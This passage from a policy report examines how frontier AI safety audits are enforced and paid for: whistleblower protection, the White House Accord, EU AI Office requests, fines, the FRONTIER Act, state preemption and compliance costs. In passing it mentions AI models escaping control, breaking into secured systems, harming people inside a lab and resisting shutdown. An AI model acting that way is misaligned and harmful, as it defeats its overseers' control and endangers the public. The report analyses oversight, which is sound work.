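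### Protecting auditors and the people who talk to them

An auditor with a secure income may still hold back if a harsh finding could lead to a lawsuit or loss of access. At a 2024 workshop, the researcher Deb Raji named the lack of protection against retaliation as one of the main barriers auditors face, according to Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 2)* (2024). Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024) reports that many speakers favoured a legal "safe harbour". Under such a rule, a company could not sue researchers or close their accounts for testing its models in good faith.

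The rule would help uninvited researchers most, since they have no contract to rely on. But an attacker caught extracting instructions for a weapon could claim to have been doing research. A law could reduce this risk by protecting only those who register a test in advance, avoid harming outsiders and report what they find to the company first.

Company staff also take risks when they help an auditor. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said that an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem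 was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a joint letter, the researchers said they feared that the company's statements about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. A developer needs rules on secrets, and an employee can break them while doing useful work with an evaluator. But if staff can't tell which conversations might get them fired, they will say less, and auditors will lose interviews that could explain why someone overrode a test. The November agreements let outside assessors talk to the OpenAI researchers and engineers responsible for the work, but how much the assessors learn will depend on whether those staff feel safe talking to them.

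Existing law leaves a gap in protection for a developer's staff who speak to outside auditors. AB 1405 stops an audit firm from punishing its own employees for reporting the firm's misconduct, but it does not mention the audited company's staff. SB 53 protects certain safety employees who report a catastrophic danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company, but that list does not include outside auditors. The California report proposes extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, according to CalMatters. The legislature could also protect anyone who answers a registered auditor's questions truthfully and within the audit's agreed scope. The developer and the auditor would then have to write down, before the audit began, which staff may speak, about what, and through which secure channel. This document would make a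 dispute like Korbak's much easier to judge.

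## Enforcing the obligations and paying for them

An auditor can report that a developer broke a safety promise, but only someone with power over the company, such as its board, a regulator or a judge, can enforce the promise. They must first learn of the breach.

| Means | Who finds a breach | Who acts | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pledge (White House Accord) | The company's own team and the auditor it hires | A committee of its board | Whatever the board decides |
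| State attorney general | Staff, watchdogs and readers of published reports; in Illinois, also the yearly auditor | The attorney general | A lawsuit and a fine |
| EU AI Office | The office, company insiders, companies that build on the model | The European Commission | Orders to fix or restrict the model, and fines |
| Court order | Whoever brings the case | A judge | The company must change or stop what it is doing |
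| Liability | The victims | A judge or jury | Damages, after the harm |

Liability can apply even when no regulator foresaw the danger. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes two bills in Congress, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, that would create rights to sue the developers and operators of AI agents that hack into computers. But a developer with $5 billion in assets that causes a $50 billion disaster can pay at most a tenth of the damage, so the threat of damages is weakest for the catastrophes that the safety laws address.

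### A pledge without penalties

President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The one-page document describes four layers of control, which the National Law Review sets out:

- The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, including whether they could break into outside systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that staff fix the problems it finds.
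- An external auditor or evaluator checks the same things independently.
- An independent committee of the board receives both sets of findings and sees that the company acts on them.

Trump called the agreement "morally binding". It has no penalties, no supervising agency, no required qualifications for auditors and no duty to publish their findings. If an auditor reports a serious fault and the board does nothing, the public may never hear about it.

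On 3 December the White House announced that the companies had agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 (CNA, 2026). They "will aim" to have the board committee review compliance by the January date. The auditors will therefore start work up to a month before the standards are due, and each company can apparently write its own standards.

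The accord could still matter, because directors who have read a damning report can't later plead ignorance to shareholders or a court. The document also suggests that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and a legislature would find that easier once six companies had tried the steps.

### What the EU AI Office has done

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information about three weeks after its powers over foundation models began on 2 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which is less likely because it was a Saturday.

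One set of requests covered security, independent evaluations and monitoring of models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but they reportedly included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a training-data summary nor joined the office's informal talks on compliance. Companies that were late with the summary but in talks with the office seem to have been left out of this round.

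A request must set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate the model itself. It can also restrict access to a model (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects more corrective orders than big fines in the first year, and thinks an order to stop using a system until it complies could hurt more than a fine.

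The office relies partly on tips. Engineers, contractors and other insiders can report a developer anonymously through a secure inbox, and a company that builds on a model can complain about the model's developer. But the public complaints tool doesn't cover the duties of foundation model developers, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). So the illustrator in the earlier example, who wants to know whether a model was trained on a drawing, can't use it to report a missing summary.

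### What a violation costs

Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. The EU can fine foundation model developers up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The FRONTIER Act, the leading federal bill, would allow fines of $1 million per violation per day, and $10 million a day for defying an emergency order.

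| Maximum fine | Amount | Share of $500 million in revenue | Share of $20 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, first violation | $1 million | 0.2% | 0.005% |
| Illinois, later violation | $3 million | 0.6% | 0.015% |
| EU | 3% or €15 million | About 3.5% | 3% |
| FRONTIER Act, one violation for 30 days | $30 million | 6% | 0.15% |
| FRONTIER Act, defying an emergency order for 30 days | $300 million | 60% | 1.5% |

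*The EU row assumes $1.15 to the euro.*

A fine deters a company only if it outweighs what the company gains by breaking the rule. Suppose a developer has $20 billion in yearly revenue and its next model will add 5%, or $1 billion a year. If it skips a required risk assessment and releases the model three weeks early, it gains about $58 million in revenue. A $3 million fine would not stop a company that considered only the money, even if the fine were guaranteed. The EU's maximum fine for this company is $600 million, which would deter it if the chance of paying the full amount were above roughly one in ten.

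State attorneys general have stronger tools outside the AI statutes. The unfair competition law that California is using against OpenAI caps penalties at $2,500 per violation, but courts can find thousands of violations and order a company to change its conduct. Bad publicity also drives away customers and staff, though only if somebody discovers the breach.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in the U.S. House in July 2026. As introduced, the bill would require two independent checks. Much as in Illinois, each large developer would hire an auditor every year to determine whether it followed its own safety framework. Very large developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need a licensed verifier to judge whether the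 framework is good enough.

That second check would fill the biggest gap in the state laws, which let developers choose their own standard. The verifier would judge whether the developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. This could permit large risks. If a model brings $50 billion in benefits and the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the model would pass with any chance of catastrophe below 5%. Few people would accept a risk close to 5% from a nuclear power station. The verifier would also need an estimate of the chance of catastrophe, which no existing test can reliably provide.

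The bill's procedural rules are stronger. The verifier would send a report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, so the developer could not redact it first. The verifier would have seven days to warn both if an earlier favourable finding no longer held, and 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce.

Licensed verifiers would be almost immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe, because a victim would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Immunity could attract more firms to the work and let them report candidly, but it removes one reason to be careful. To keep verifiers careful, the bill would instead require the department to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out to be unsafe, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate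 fix that the developer failed to make.

The Secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. If the Secretary served a provisional order on 1 March, the developer would have until 11 March to ask for a hearing. The Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request, and the order would lapse by 15 April. To keep the restriction, the Secretary would have to issue a final order with written findings before then. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after a new finding.

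The developer could challenge a provisional order in court only on constitutional grounds until a final order replaced it. Anyone who wilfully defied an order could go to prison for up to ten years. In return, no other federal official, including the President, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

Anthropic has shared a draft bill with members of Congress that would require a judge's approval before the government could halt a model. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review the largest developers and report imminent dangers within 72 hours. The department would then have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a near-term risk of a disaster at least as large as those the state laws cover. The danger would have to come from a biological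 weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from control.

Anthropic has an obvious interest in making its models harder to halt. But a judge is a sensible safeguard, because an administration could otherwise use a six-week suspension to punish a company it disliked. Involving a judge need not cause a long delay, since American courts can issue temporary orders within hours. A stronger objection is that the draft's list of dangers is too short. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the draft would not let the department stop a model that was about to help someone make a chemical weapon.

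### Overriding state law

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for independent audits, incident reports and disclosure about catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois safety laws as the targets. The bill's wording is less clear. A developer would argue that the clause blocks all three statutes, and a state could reply that a law it passed in 2025 is not "new".

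States could still regulate how companies use AI, protect children and enforce general laws. AB 2013, California's training-data law, would probably survive because it isn't about catastrophic risk. The June draft of the Great American AI Act would instead have overridden AB 2013 and other state rules on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

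Supporters of a federal override of state rules argue that fifty sets of rules cost companies more than one federal set, and that a single state should not govern a national industry. The White House agrees. In February it told Utah's Senate leader that a Republican's bill on safety plans and incident reports was "unfixable", and the bill died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

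Opponents reply that states have acted while Congress has not. Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the June draft would turn a floor for state legislation "into a federal ceiling". In a letter, 203 lawmakers from 42 states warned that the industry would use the clause to ask courts to strike down state measures. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, denies that the President or the Federal Trade Commission can override state law without Congress, as Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports.

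The argument for a single rulebook is weaker for frontier safety than for AI law in general, because the three states' statutes are already similar and only a handful of companies must comply with them. The July text could also have left a period with no rules. It set no delay for its override of state law, but gave large developers a year to publish a framework and hire their first auditor. If the bill had become law on 1 March 2027, California might have had to stop enforcing SB 53 that day, although developers' frameworks would not have been due under federal law until March 2028.

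On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a new version of the bill that would override only weaker state laws. The new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan had not released the full text. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but a bill still needs Trump's signature or enough votes to overcome a veto.

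If federal law sets only a minimum standard, someone has to decide which law is stricter. California's 15-day deadline for incident reports is clearly weaker than the July bill's 72-hour deadline. Audit requirements are harder to compare because Illinois requires audits of frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue, while the July bill applies mainly based on spending, so each law would cover some companies that the other misses. Congress could avoid many lawsuits by letting states enforce any duty that a company can meet while also obeying federal law.

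### What compliance costs and who pays

The most prominent estimate in the override debate comes from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies. Its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, calculated in November 2025 that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and that the figure relies on CCIA's own assumptions. The estimate covers state AI laws of every kind, so it is of very little use for working out the cost of a safety audit.

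The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, and that verifying that compliance would cost another €3,000 to €7,500. The total is 5% to 9% of the system's price. But the Commission made this estimate before it planned to regulate foundation models, and auditing a frontier developer is a different kind of work.

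Few cost figures for frontier audits are public, but a rough estimate is possible. Ten auditors working for six months, at $500,000 a year each including overheads, cost $2.5 million. If the developer's staff spend as much time answering them, at the same rate, the total is $5 million. Computing is extra, and METR's six-day inquiry at OpenAI used credits worth about $400,000. Without computing, the audit would equal 1% of revenue for a company that brings in $500 million and 0.025% for one that brings in $20 billion.

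Large developers can easily afford the audits, but the fines may be too low to deter them from skipping them. A company that skipped its first two Illinois audits would save about $10 million on these assumptions and risk $4 million in fines, if a court counted one violation a year. Illinois could fix this by setting the fine as a multiple of the audit's cost or a share of revenue.

The audit duties exempt most small companies. Illinois's revenue test also exempts well-funded laboratories with few sales, but the July version of the FRONTIER Act would cover some of them. For example, a laboratory that over three years took in $60 million and spent $1.2 billion on AI would owe the yearly audit. A $5 million audit would equal a quarter of its average yearly revenue but only about 1.3% of the $400 million a year it spends on AI, so it could pay for the audit.

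Taxpayers would also pay some of the cost. The June draft set aside $300 million over three years for a federal overseer, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would charge large developers fees, but only to cover the cost of registering them.

Developers of open-weight models can publish a framework as cheaply as other developers, but they can't obey an order to withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. An emergency order would cover altered versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. It would bind the developer, its affiliates, and anyone who knew of the order and worked with them. Someone with no connection to them would be free to keep running a copy. Regulators who want to control open models therefore have to act before release, which gives developers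 reason to fear that regulators will be too cautious.

The rules would also be harder to enforce abroad. The EU can base a foreign developer's fine on its worldwide turnover, but it may struggle to collect from a company with no European assets. Restricting access to a model works when it is a hosted service, but hardly at all when its weights are on a public website. An American rule could therefore burden domestic companies while a Chinese laboratory's free model stayed available. Regulators can reduce the foreign developer's advantage by applying the same duties to cloud companies that host its model for customers, though those companies could not give an auditor the original training records.

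### The case for more regulation, and for less

Developers that support audits have a commercial reason as well as a safety one. A company that spends six weeks testing a model falls behind a rival that doesn't, unless the law requires both to test. Anthropic and OpenAI backed the Illinois audit requirement. Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws, so its support for regulation is partly support for a single regulator.

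Trade groups mostly prioritize the single rulebook. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council supported the June draft, with its three-year override. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, warns against overly restrictive rules that are "not calibrated for risk". His concern is reasonable, and the FRONTIER Act largely addresses it by limiting its heaviest duties to a few companies.

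Critics who favour free markets doubt that a new regulator could keep up with AI and fear that its rules would slow useful products. The White House's March 2026 framework takes this position, opposing a new federal rulemaking body for AI and relying on existing agencies and industry-led standards (Lennett, 2026, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*). Existing agencies know medicine or banking well, but none of them is responsible for a general model that escapes during training.

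Some free-market advocates accept audits because independent verifiers can change their methods faster than Congress can change a law. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation praises the FRONTIER Act as "light-touch" for this reason. *Broad Coalition Lauds Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Lori Trahan's office, quotes him alongside AVERI, a research institute that promotes AI audits. AVERI called the bill the strongest federal proposal so far, but wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready.

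Civil-rights and labour groups need the states to remain free to act, because the federal safety bills would not help an applicant whom a hiring model wrongly rejects. EPIC called the White House framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems", and objected when Colorado dropped many of its testing requirements. Public Citizen and the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, criticised the June draft's override of state law. The FRONTIER Act's narrower override leaves the states most of their freedom to act, but the act adds no federal duty to check training data or test for bias.

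Public Knowledge, a consumer group, wants binding rules during development, before release and afterwards. Its analyst Nicholas Garcia wrote that the frontier needs "real rules, not voluntary guardrails", according to *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)"* from Lori Trahan's office.

Others consider even a binding audit too weak, because an auditor usually reports after the company has acted. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a proposal by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal to make developers of the most powerful models submit them to the Department of Energy for testing before release. This is closer to how regulators approve medicines. It would catch some dangers earlier, but officials would need tests good enough to justify a refusal. Testing before release also doesn't address harm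 that a model causes while still inside the laboratory, as OpenAI's did in July.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would forbid releasing superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. The argument for a pause is that nobody can yet show that the next model will be controllable, and paying damages can't undo a catastrophe. The objection is that developers abroad would continue, and the public would wait longer for medical and other benefits.

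The ban's scope would depend on how the bill defines superintelligence. According to Crowell & Moring, the criteria include being able to speed up AI research, enter secured systems without authorisation, and keep running when someone tries to shut the system down. Several current models have broken into secured systems. If meeting one criterion were enough, the ban would apply to models that companies sell today. If a model had to meet all of them, a developer could argue that its most dangerous model was exempt because staff could still switch it off.
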